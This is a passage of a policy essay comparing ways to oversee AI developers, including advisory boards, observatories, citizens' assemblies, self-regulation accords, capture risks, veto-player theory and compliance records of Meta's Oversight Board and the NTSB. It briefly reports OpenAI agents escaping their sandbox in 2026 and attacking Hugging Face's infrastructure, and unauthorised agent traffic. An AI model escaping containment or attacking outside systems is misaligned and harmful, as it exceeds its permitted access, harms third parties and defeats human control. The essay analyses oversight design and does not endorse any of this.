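Checking takes people and money, and an overseer has to decide who will do it. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways the US Congress can monitor government agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress searches for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing agencies and holding hearings. With "fire alarms", it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups watch the agencies and complain. Magazinnik's lecture slides for *Introduction to the American Political Process* list access to information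 and the right to challenge an agency in court as examples of such rules.

On this account, legislators prefer alarms because other people pay for the monitoring and complaints arrive only about things that voters care about. An agency that expects a complaint may also behave better beforehand. For AI, a government institute that tests models acts as a patrol. Alarms include a whistleblower line, a public register of incidents, a right to sue, and a published safety report that outside researchers can scrutinize.

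Alarms have well-known faults. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon 2021) points out that students complain to a professor about grades that are too low, never too high. Similarly, a chatbot user whom the model refuses will complain, while one who gets help with a cyberattack will not. People with extreme aims may also sound the alarm so often that everyone stops listening. The paper's own analysis of elections concludes that a challenger's warnings can inform voters very well, but only if voters can verify them with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent calls the warnings fake, and voters often ignore them.

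Before an AI model is released, hardly anyone outside the company can complain, because the harm has not happened. Staff can, but only if they recognise what they see, and OpenAI's engineers took about two months to grasp what their agents' unauthorised traffic meant. Relying on complaints therefore suits harms that users notice, such as bad medical advice from a model, but somebody has to actively check unreleased models for dangerous abilities.

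Developers can also influence which alarms exist. Magazinnik's slides cite Rachel Potter's criticism that agencies can move first and shape procedures to their advantage, rather than simply submit to them. A company that writes its own template for safety reports has the same opportunity.

### Designs built on advice and evidence

*How to design an AI ethics board*, an April 2023 paper by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, offers an early design for an advisory body close to the company. It sets out five choices for the company: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources. The board could advise directors, review releases, support risk assessments, check how the company manages risk, interpret its ethical principles or take reports from whistleblowers. It could do most of this if it had access to the company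 and could report directly to the directors. But Schuett and colleagues warn that the board usually cannot force directors to act, and that other teams might test less carefully if they relied on its reviews.

A right to give advice does not help much when the company chooses whether to ask for it. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Axon, the maker of Tasers, resigned after the company announced a plan for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Google closed its external advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of the members.

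Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, wanted an international body instead. Their model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, though the observatory would have to work much faster. It would have six jobs:

- a standard global database of incidents
- a register of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects
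- shared figures on spending, uses and where the work happens
- working groups on effects in areas such as jobs, education and health
- model laws and policy options that governments could adapt
- an annual report, with forecasts for the next two or three years

The observatory would mostly provide facts and analysis and leave governments to decide what should be done. Mulgan and colleagues say this work is necessary for more serious regulation, since governments cannot sensibly regulate what they do not understand. They also suggest rewarding employees who report harmful or illegal acts, which would add insiders' reports to the observatory's own monitoring.

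The proposal is weakest on how the observatory would get its data. Mulgan and colleagues complain that companies deliberately keep much of the important work secret, and would ideally have the observatory set rules for access to models, but they propose no penalty for companies that refuse. The observatory could summarize published research without one, but would probably need one to keep a register of systems that developers would rather not discuss. The UN's scientific panel now does part of the summarizing, but the experts who signed the October 2026 letter were still asking for somebody to track containment failures.

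Advisory citizens' assemblies would supply judgments about what people want from AI and which risks they will accept. Connected by Data's *Options for a Global Citizens Assembly on AI* (2024), a project with the ISWE Foundation, used interviews, focus groups and workshops to prepare an options paper for that September's UN Summit of the Future. The project examined which questions an assembly should take, how to make it inclusive, which institutions it should connect to, and how it would give citizens a powerful voice. It was right to treat the last two as part of the design, because an assembly can deliberate well and still have no designated recipient for its report. Belgium had set a national precedent earlier that year, when 60 randomly chosen Belgians spent three weekends on AI as part of the country's presidency of the EU.

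In August 2026 the political theorist Landemore proposed a faster and much larger three-tier process in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and produce a draft global constitution within months. People would then test and correct the draft in online discussions facilitated by AI. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

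The main attraction is speed, but Landemore acknowledges the drawbacks. The first draft would rest on an unrepresentative group, and the models summarising that group's views have their own values. She cites a comparison by The Economist of 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries, which found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. The companies would also control the models used to summarise public opinion about those companies.

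No court would enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments invoke and campaigners cite, damaging violators' reputations. She concedes that many signatories violate the declaration daily and that its influence grew over decades, which is a long time in AI. She also expects those who refuse to join to lose access to joint research and chip deals. That would be a serious sanction, but someone who controls the chips would have to impose it.

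Landemore's own example of Anthropic shows how easily a company can go back to making decisions without the public. Anthropic experimented with public input in 2023, but nothing obliged it to ask the public again. It published a new constitution for its models in January 2026. By Landemore's account, a small internal team wrote it with advice from the model and a few outside experts.

### Who could act on the information

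None of these designs gives the advisers control over a release. If the designs work, they do so by informing people who have some power over the developer. At least six groups have such power.

| Who | What they can do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Hold hearings, pass laws, fund regulators | A problem that existing law leaves open |
| Courts | Award damages, order a company to stop | Records of what the company knew, and when |
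| Investors | Vote against directors, refuse new money | Risks that could cost the company money |
| Insurers | Raise the price of cover or refuse it | Incident data good enough to set a price |
| Staff | Refuse work, resign, report misconduct | Test results and management's decisions |
| Press | Alert all the others | Documents and people willing to talk |

Insurers, investors and courts need different information, so a single public report will not serve them all. Insurers need incident counts in a standard form, while courts need evidence such as an email in which an engineer warned a manager, which no company would volunteer in an annual report. Independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check a developer's claims, could serve investors and insurers but would be less useful to courts.

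The routes also depend on one another. A journalist's story can lead to a hearing, and documents from the hearing can support a lawsuit. Staff are unusual because they know things before a release and can act without waiting for anyone. Schuett and colleagues note that employees can threaten to leave if a company violates its principles, and that outsiders can more easily hold a company to its principles when those principles are public. But staff at a developer often have a large financial stake in its success, so they are a less dependable check than their knowledge would suggest.

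### What happens if nobody acts

Critics reply that a published warning changes nothing if all six groups ignore it. Legislators may have other priorities, investors may want the launch, and each group may assume that another will act. A developer that expects this has no reason to change its plans.

Research on Congress gives the objection some support. Hall and Miler (2008) observe that procedures that let outsiders complain reduce the need for legislators to intervene, but someone in Congress still occasionally has to take a complaint up with the agency. They add that political scientists know far less about when individual legislators do this than about the procedures themselves. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes an older dispute in which some scholars assume that experts will mislead the legislators who delegate to them, so that delegation amounts to abdication,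 while others assume that oversight is enough to contain the problem.

Supporters of information rights can answer that disclosure can influence a developer even when a response is not certain. Suppose each of the six groups had a 15% chance of acting on a disclosure. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would act would be about 62%. But the groups influence one another, and in a boom they may all be enthusiastic about AI at once, so the figure could be much lower. The size of the response also matters. A 62% chance of an awkward hearing will not stop a launch worth billions, though it may well persuade a company to spend another week on tests.

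There is also evidence that questioning works. Feinstein finds in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on what agencies do, even though Congress is poorly designed for holding them. But agency officials know that Congress can also rewrite their agency's powers and cut its budget, so the finding is better evidence for questioning by a body with hard powers in reserve than by one with none. This suggests that an AI oversight body without such powers should have a standing right to report to a legislature or regulator that has them, and to receive a reply by a fixed date.

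Supporters also argue that starting with information loses nothing, because a body will need the same knowledge if it later gains a veto. The calculation from Aghion and Tirole's model supports this. The risk is that developers will offer reports in place of binding rules and legislators will accept. A law could guard against this by setting a date to reconsider the body's powers, using its record of refused requests and unanswered recommendations as evidence.

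Some decisions cannot wait for a public hearing. If a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, a hearing three months later will not retrieve the copies. Publicity can still help before such a release if outsiders have the test results early enough and someone with the authority to delay the release is paying attention.

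## The case against giving such bodies hard powers

Even if someone needs the authority to delay a dangerous release, it does not have to be an elected council, a citizens' assembly or a committee of stakeholders. Opponents of giving hard powers to such bodies make four arguments, about competence, responsibility, capture and the number of vetoes. They also disagree with one another. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, trusts developers to restrain themselves, while Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, thinks the largest developers should be kept from writing the rules.

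### Competence and speed

In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) divides AI governance into four tasks and asks which of them suit an assembly. Xiyue favors assemblies but has doubts about what they should decide.

| Task | Should an assembly do it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| State values, including how much risk society will accept | Yes | It is a judgment about shared purposes, and slow deliberation helps |
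| Diagnose a technical incident | No | It takes speed and specialised knowledge, and sharing the details could create new risks |
| Choose an emergency response | Only by helping to set limits in advance | Officials must act fast, but within limits the public has accepted |
| Review whether institutions acted legitimately | Yes | Members can compare what happened with agreed norms |

The attack on Hugging Face shows how the division might work. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox in July 2026, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure. An assembly could have said beforehand whether developers may run hacking tests on that scale and what officials may shut down if agents escape. Afterwards, it could have judged whether OpenAI had taken enough care. It would have been little use for reading the network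 logs.

Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, sets out the broader case for expert leadership before arguing for a mixture of expertise and public participation. Scientific questions are settled by evidence rather than by majority vote. Some decisions are also too urgent for a citizens' assembly. The French climate convention of 2019 held seven sessions over several months, and an assembly on that timetable could not decide in time whether to withdraw a model that criminals are using today. Landemore prefers an online consultation because there may not be a few years available for in-person assemblies, but even her faster process would take months.

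Ter-Minassian replies that many decisions about AI concern effects on society that anyone can understand, and that lay people have dealt with technical matters before with experts' help. She reports, as an example on the other side, that epidemiologists' expertise overrode public opinion in the COVID-19 lockdowns. That example looks weaker than it first appears, because epidemiologists could estimate how many infections a school closure would prevent, but their training did not equip them to judge how much education was worth giving up for it.

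A slow body can also delegate. Its members could employ engineers and authorise a duty officer to suspend a model for 72 hours under conditions the members had set in advance. The officer would have most of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority in an emergency, but the members would still have decided what counted as an emergency.

If the argument about competence is right, lay members should not diagnose incidents or manage emergencies, but they could still make binding rules in advance. Xiyue's limits on emergency action would reassure nobody unless they bound officials, though the post does not say who would enforce them. The competence argument is much weaker against an elected or multi-stakeholder body with a permanent technical staff. It rests on reasoning about the tasks, illustrated by the French convention, so it doesn't show how badly an assembly would perform those Xiyue rules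 out.

### Leaving responsibility with the company

A developer usually knows its models better than any outsider and can change them faster. If an oversight body had to approve every release, the developer might treat approval as the end of its duty. After an accident, the developer could defend itself by citing the approval, and the body by citing what the developer had failed to tell it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is his administration's new term for AI. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Infosecurity Magazine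 reports that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The accord has four layers of controls and audits. On 3 December, the signatories met members of the administration's AI task force and set dates for each layer. CNA lists the dates, citing a White House statement.

| Layer | What the company is to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
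| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The accord's dates make compliance easier to check, since a company either has an auditor on 1 January or it doesn't. The accord is much looser about the audit itself. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's directors. An auditor who finds that the controls don't work can tell the directors, but the accord gives no outsider the power to stop the release.

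Zuckerberg gave the fullest defence of this approach two weeks before the signing, when he rejected calls for a coordinated slowdown. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports his argument that people will not want agents that ignore their instructions, so a developer with unreliable models will lose customers and may also be liable for the harm they cause. Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security without asking its competitors to wait. He also suggested that developers spend most of their computing power on products for people rather than on racing to build AI that improves itself. In ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly describes safety as an engineering problem and expects the market to hold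 companies to account.

Customers are a good check on a model that fails its own users, but a poor one on a model that harms other people. A customer planning a cyberattack wants an agent that follows instructions, and Hugging Face did not need to be an OpenAI customer to be harmed by OpenAI's agents.

Liability covers harm to outsiders, but only up to what a company can pay. Suppose an early launch would earn a developer $2 billion and carry a 1% chance of an accident that costs other people $500 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the launch is a net loss for society. If the developer could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and it gains by launching. These numbers are invented, but a developer's expected loss is smaller than the expected damage whenever the worst accident would cost more than the company is worth.

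Congress could weaken liability further. MacCleery (2026) writes in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* that the White House, in its national AI framework of March 2026, urges Congress to shield developers from liability. An administration can't easily rely on lawsuits to discipline developers while asking Congress to limit those lawsuits.

Others reject voluntary arrangements outright. In The Standard's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount*, Senator Bernie Sanders says technology leaders cannot be trusted to keep their pledges and calls for binding international rules. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries outside the United States and China, such as India, Japan and Brazil, admit AI companies to their combined markets only after compulsory testing and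 independent audits. Neither proposal depends on an elected or multi-stakeholder body, so both are arguments against self-policing rather than for a new assembly.

The worry about divided responsibility is reasonable, but lawmakers could address much of it by specifying that approval never reduces a developer's liability. The remaining objection is to outsiders approving routine releases. It applies less to a power to stop a model in an emergency, and hardly at all to information rights. Zuckerberg himself wants a larger and more varied group of independent evaluators.

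### Seats for industry, capture and cartels

In Cohere's 13 September 2026 post *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez accuses the dominant American developers of seeking a cartel under the pretext of protecting the public. His immediate target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for slower AI development and a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few large companies deciding what they are.

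Gomez's main precedent is the credit-rating agency. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three companies whose bond ratings would count under its capital rules, but published no criteria for adding a fourth. Bond issuers paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three agencies, and they went on to give top grades to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. Gomez also cites European carmakers, who lobbied in 1985 for an exemption from competition law. They argued that manufacturers should control who sold and repaired cars because cars were complex and safety-critical.

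The credit rating agencies are a useful warning. They had official recognition and little competition, and the companies they graded paid them. Under the White House Accord, each developer already hires and pays its own auditor. An oversight body with hard powers would add official weight to whatever grade that auditor gave.

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) explains how a safety rule can help the company that asks for it. Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators by itself and wants governments to require the same of its competitors, which would impose on them a burden that Anthropic has already taken on. The article argues that Anthropic plays both roles in what the economist Bruce Yandle called a "Bootleggers and Baptists" alliance, named after the preachers who supported bans on selling alcohol and the smugglers who profited from them.

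A rule can be good even if its supporters profit from it. Cohere also has a commercial interest, since it competes with the companies Gomez criticises. But mixed motives matter more when the people who have them can vote. Suppose a body has nine members, three of them from the largest developers, and a release needs seven votes. Those three could block any smaller rival's model and cite safety as the reason. If the body could only advise, the rival could launch despite an unfavourable report.

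American antitrust officials are sceptical of the waiver but do not oppose cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. Under a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, companies can already share technical details of threats as long as they leave out prices, output and business plans. ProMarket suggests that officials could review a coalition's plans in advance to check that its security reasons are real and that its best practices do not become barriers to new companies.

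This answers Gomez fairly well where companies exchange information, but it doesn't help much with a joint power to stop. Holland & Knight warns that an agreement among developers to slow down could count as competitors restricting output, and the 2014 statement does not clearly cover the pace of development or the timing of releases. A public authority could avoid this problem by ordering all developers to slow down, which is roughly what Gomez favors. He told a summit in Toronto that solutions would come from the public and government, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*).

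His objection therefore counts against giving developers votes on each other's releases, whether in a multi-stakeholder body or in the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning. It does not count against a regulator or an assembly chosen by lot. Developers without votes would still have some influence, however. Abdu and Jacobs, in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, note that the companies that create AI also play a large part in designing and marketing the tests used to evaluate it. A body with no industry members could still judge models by the industry's own measures.

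### Existing mandates and too many vetoes

Elected legislatures can already create regulators and give them powers. Opponents of hard powers argue that an oversight body with its own veto duplicates the legislature's democratic mandate and makes every later decision harder.

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) proposes that Congress establish an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data. It compares American technology policy to software that engineers keep patching because nobody has time to rebuild it. The government relies on laws written for other industries, and each quick fix makes the next one harder. The paper criticizes improvised regulation rather than citizens' assemblies, but a new body with a veto could easily become another quick fix if Congress added it before settling what the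 regulator should do.

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the theory behind the worry about vetoes, most fully in his book *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. A change can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo, so adding another veto player can shrink the set of possible changes or leave it the same, but never enlarge it.

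In one example, safety rules range from 0 (no rules) to 10 (the strictest possible), and the present rule is at 4. A legislature's ideal is 7 and a regulator's is 8, and each accepts any rule closer to its ideal than the present one. Both will accept any rule between 4 and 10, so any of these can pass. An oversight body then gains a veto over the new rule.

| The body's ideal rule | New rules it would accept | Rules that can still pass |
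|---|---|---|
| 3 | Between 2 and 4 | None |
| 5 | Between 4 and 6 | Between 4 and 6 |
| 7.5 | Between 4 and 10 | Between 4 and 10 |

The middle row is troubling for supporters of multi-stakeholder bodies. A body whose ideal is 5 wants stricter rules than today's 4, but it blocks a move to 7 because 7 is further from its ideal than 4 is. Industry members could pull a body's position down this far without opposing regulation at all. In the bottom row, the extra veto changes nothing because the body's ideal lies between those of the legislature and the regulator, which Tsebelis calls absorption. The number of vetoes therefore matters less than how much the new body disagrees with the existing veto holders.

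Vetoes protect strict rules as well as weak ones. If a rule's strictness were 9 and the legislature and regulator agreed to relax it to 7.5, a body that wanted 10 would veto the change, and the rule would stay at 9. People who want safer AI might sensibly oppose a new veto while the rules are weak and welcome it once they are strong. But legislators usually have to design the body before they know whether the rules will be weak or strong.

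The argument also reverses when the veto applies to releases instead of rules, because the default is then that no model launches. If every launch needs consent, more vetoes mean fewer launches. This could still hurt safety if every new version needs the same consent, because a repair to a model already in use would have to wait too. A charter could exempt changes that only tighten safeguards, but someone would have to decide which changes qualify.

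An oversight body that can order a developer to stop can change the status quo alone, so this power makes at least one kind of safety measure easier. It adds a veto only if the developer needs the body's consent to start again. Tsebelis's theory is therefore a good reason not to let an oversight body veto laws and regulations, but a much weaker reason to deny it the power to stop developers.

MacCleery's article suggests the best reply to the argument about mandates: a legislature may have a mandate and not use it. She describes how Colorado's AI law, the first comprehensive one in any American state, lost its duty of care, its ban on algorithmic discrimination and its impact assessments after more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked against it. In its framework, the White House also advised Congress not to create a new regulator. Congress can reject this advice, but anyone who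 tells citizens to rely on an expert agency has to consider that the agency may never be created. An oversight body might have the same problem, since the same lobbyists could try to weaken the law that creates it.

The executive branch has shown that it can stop a developer. Ramzanali and Lenhart recount that Anthropic had to cut off access to its latest models in June 2026 after the Commerce Department invoked export controls on national security grounds. The government lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman regard this kind of regulation by presidential action as less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rulemaking. Elected officials had a mandate and acted quickly, but the mandate alone did not give the public a settled rule or an open procedure.

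A legislature could pass a law that gives a named body a narrow power to stop developers' work and sets a date when that power expires. The body would then act on the legislature's mandate instead of competing with it, and legislators could take the power back if the body misused it.

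## Whether recommendations are followed when nothing compels it

A law of that kind could take years to pass, and until then most outsiders can only advise AI developers. The three positions first disagree about how much advice achieves alone. Advocates of hard powers expect companies to follow advice that costs them little and ignore the rest, while supporters of information rights expect that answering publicly will lead companies to follow some of the costly advice too. Several bodies have made recommendations for years without power to enforce them, and their records provide a test of both expectations. The results depend heavily on who counted the adopted recommendations and how they defined "adopted".

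### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has a long, well-documented record. It issues binding rulings on posts after a full review, a rapid review in an emergency, or a summary review when Meta has already reversed its decision. With a ruling, the Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules or to how Meta enforces them. Meta may refuse these recommendations but must respond to them within 60 days.

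The binding rulings reach very few posts. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions in 2024. *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* points out that the Board's remit also excludes political advertising and the ranking of posts in users' feeds. So most of the Board's influence must come from its recommendations.

Yoshino and Lemos write that the Oversight Board had made more than 300 recommendations to Meta by July 2026, and that Meta had adopted about 75% of them in whole or in part, by the Board's count. The annual report gives a similar figure, 74%, but uses a looser measure that covers recommendations Meta has carried out, is working on, or describes as work it already does. *Burden of Proof*, by Shiffman, Miller and colleagues, explains how the Board classifies recommendations. In its first year, the Board only noted whether Meta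 agreed. It set up a committee in July 2021 to check whether Meta had carried them out, and now credits Meta with doing so only if the company has supplied proof.

| What happened to the recommendation | December 2023 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta proved that it had carried it out | 17% | 19% |
| Meta proved that it had carried out a central part | 10% | 15% |
| Meta reported progress | 33% | 28% |
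| Meta claimed to have done it, or to do it already, without proof | 19% | 15% |
| Meta declined, omitted or reframed it | 20% | 23% |

The percentages for August 2025 are the Board's counts divided by their total of 315. The first four rows add up to 77%, more than the 74% in the headline, and the Board doesn't explain the difference.

By August 2025, there was proof that Meta had followed 34% of the recommendations at least in part. Excluding those still in progress, the share was 47%, up from 41% in December 2023. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because Meta sometimes withholds the evidence for privacy or security reasons, or never collected it. The figure of "about 75% adopted" covers what Meta has done or says it is doing, and only about half of that is backed by proof.

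Meta's own figures are higher and use an even looser standard, because they include recommendations whose feasibility the company was only exploring. Meta (2022) claimed a rate of 75% for the first 130 recommendations, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) claims 80% for the 326 it had answered by the end of 2025.

Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* (2026), a table of the company's replies, lists 39 between 1 August 2025 and 7 August 2026. Meta agreed to carry out 6 of these recommendations in full and 15 in part, said it was already doing 5, refused 2, and was still assessing the feasibility of 11. It rarely refused outright, but it often took a long time to decide. Of the eight recommendations that Meta answered between 25 July and 11 August 2025, seven were still under assessment about a year later. A duty to reply within 60 days doesn't help much if a company can meet it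 by saying that it is still assessing the recommendation.

Meta also marks a recommendation "Complete" once it has done what it promised in its reply, which can be less than the Board asked for. In 2024 the company shut CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to follow public posts, and offered a replacement. The Board recommended that former users get access to the new tool within three weeks of applying. To show compliance, Meta was to provide a full list of the former users and proof that at least 75% of them had waited three weeks or less. Meta declined to share the list, described a new application portal, and marked the recommendation "Complete" in the appendix to its report on the second half of 2025. For another recommendation, the Board had asked for a survey in which 75% of researchers found the new tool adequate. Meta closed it by citing its conversations with users and a public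 log of improvements.

### Which recommendations Meta follows

Over half of the recommendations that the Board could verify by December 2023 concerned the wording of Meta's content rules. Changes to enforcement made up nearly half of those still in progress. Shiffman and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Meta can easily prove that it changed the wording of a rule, because the rules are public. Enforcement changes require altering software and staff procedures across several teams, and only internal data can show that they happened.

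Meta's response was similarly mixed on "cross-check", a system that gave posts by celebrities and politicians an extra layer of review before Meta could remove them. Reuters' *Meta tweaks its controversial cross-check system for VIPs* reports that the company accepted most of the Board's recommendations but rejected some that would have made the system more transparent or reduced its bias toward public figures.

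Still, some of the changes Meta made were substantial. After the Board ruled on an altered video of President Biden, Meta began to label content made or changed with AI. Over 29 days in October 2024, users viewed more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. Another recommendation led Meta to let users who break a rule for the first time avoid a penalty by completing a short lesson, and nearly 3 million users started one within three months. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) credits the Board's guidance with clearer notices to users whose posts the company removes after a government report.

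These numbers measure how many people a change reached, and Meta might have made some of the changes anyway. For example, other large technology companies were introducing AI labels at around the same time. The Board's best evidence of an effect concerns the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely "martyr", which had caused more removals than any other word. After Meta relaxed its rule, the Board's data team found that the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word was 19.5% higher. People's use of the word also depends on the news, so the rule change may not explain the whole increase. Meta had also asked for the Board's opinion on this rule, which suggests that it was already willing to reconsider.

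Outside assessments disagree, partly because they measure different things. Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, credits the Board with meaningful independence and meaningful reforms to Meta's moderation. Chu (2026), in *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance*, argues that the Board doesn't assess whether its decisions lead to meaningful change. That seems too harsh, because the Board has tracked its recommendations since 2021 and now publishes some data on their effects. But Meta supplies much of that data and chooses what to supply.

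The Cato Institute's *New Report Analyzing Meta's Oversight Board Finds Mixed Impact Advancing Free Expression* summarises a former Meta policy employee's study of more than 100 cases. He found that the Board had corrected errors in dozens of cases, a tiny fraction of those that users had referred to it. Among the cases that set broader norms, about 60% expanded free expression and 40% restricted it. Someone who shares his commitment to free expression would not want Meta to follow all of the Board's advice, and so would not necessarily welcome a high adoption rate.

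The hardest test so far came in January 2025, when Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and cut back automatic scanning for less severe violations. The Board had no way to delay the changes and could respond only after they took effect. The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that the Board made 17 recommendations about the overhaul that April. One asked Meta to assess how the new rules might harm LGBTQIA+ people and to reduce the risks, and another asked it to drop the term "transgenderism" from its policy. Meta answered both in June 2025 and was still assessing their feasibility in August 2026. Meta had meanwhile renewed its funding for the Board's trust, which left the Board secure enough to criticise the overhaul.

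### Accident investigators with a regulator behind them

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It can't write rules, impose fines or ground an aircraft. It publishes what it believes caused an accident and recommends changes to regulators, companies and others. The NTSB has long reported that recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations.

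The NTSB decides whether a response is good enough, which makes its count stricter than Meta's in one respect. But it also accepts alternative measures it considers adequate, and a recommendation that takes 20 years can still count as a success, so an 80% acceptance rate doesn't mean that 80% of dangers are removed promptly.

The longest waits are for recommendations that require expensive equipment across a whole industry. After a collision in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB began to call for automatic train control, which can stop a train when its driver misses a signal. Congress made it compulsory on many lines in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and railways finished installing it on those lines at the end of 2020. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in 1996 and killed all 230 people on board, the NTSB recommended ways to keep such tanks from igniting. The Federal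 Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, took until 2008 to require such measures on many airliners.

In both cases the investigators argued for action and someone else ordered it. This is the main difficulty in using the NTSB as a model for purely advisory AI oversight. Many of its recommendations go to the FAA or another regulator that can bind a whole industry, so no airline has to bear a cost that its competitors avoid. When the NTSB addresses the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, the department must also reply within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. The high acceptance rate is good evidence for giving expert advice to a capable regulator, but much weaker evidence that an AI developer would follow the same advice if no regulator could require it.

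### Promises to citizens' assemblies

The French climate convention of 2019–20 relied on a president's promise, rather than a regulator, to get its recommendations followed. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, produced 149 proposals for cutting emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level. Emmanuel Macron had promised that, "without a filter", he would submit the proposals to a referendum or to parliament, or have the government implement them directly. The proposals were never binding, although some advocates of assemblies describe them that way. No law obliged Macron to keep his promise, and he could not force parliament to approve the proposals.

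President Macron rejected three proposals from France's Citizens' Convention on Climate almost as soon as he received them, including a lower speed limit on motorways. A fourth, to write environmental protection into the first article of the constitution, failed in 2021 because the two chambers of parliament could not agree on the wording. Ter-Minassian reports that most proposals did not take effect in their original form and that the climate law of 2021 weakened several important ones.

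Counts of how many of the rest were adopted vary with how much dilution the counter accepts. The government counted a majority as adopted at least in part. The environmental news site Reporterre counted only those the government had taken up intact, and found about a tenth. In February 2021, the members scored the government's response at 3.3 out of 10 on average. If a proposal would ban something by 2025 and the law restricts it from 2030, the result can count as a success, a partial success or a failure, so none of these figures is much use unless readers can compare the wording of the proposal with that of the law.

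Ireland's assemblies have a better reputation, mainly because of two votes. A constitutional convention with 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair recommended same-sex marriage in 2013, and 62% of voters approved it in 2015. A later assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended replacing the constitutional ban on most abortions, and 66% of voters agreed in 2018. Neither assembly could call a referendum. Governments chose to hold them, and under the Irish constitution voters made the final decision.

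The full record is more mixed. The government promised a referendum on the convention's proposal to lower the voting age to 16, then dropped the referendum. In 2015 voters rejected the convention's proposal to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates. In 2024 they rejected two amendments on family and care that followed a third assembly. The government had worded the amendments more narrowly than the assembly wanted.

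The Irish arrangement had some advantages over the French one. The government had agreed to respond to each of the convention's recommendations within four months. Politicians sat among the convention's members and could later defend its conclusions in parliament. A referendum also let ministers act on a divisive question without taking responsibility for the answer. But Irish governments chose most of the topics, and they may have chosen ones they were already willing to act on. The assemblies probably made change easier, but they may not have changed an unwilling government's mind.

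A global assembly would lack even this kind of recipient. Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) make this point in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, even though Chwalisz runs a foundation that promotes citizens' assemblies. They find it hard to identify any concrete effect of the 2022 global assembly on climate, beyond its value to those who took part. Its declaration was seven single-sentence statements addressed to governments and people everywhere. Verhulst and Chwalisz prefer local and regional assemblies because a city or a hospital can put a recommendation into practice.

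### Residents judging genetic engineering

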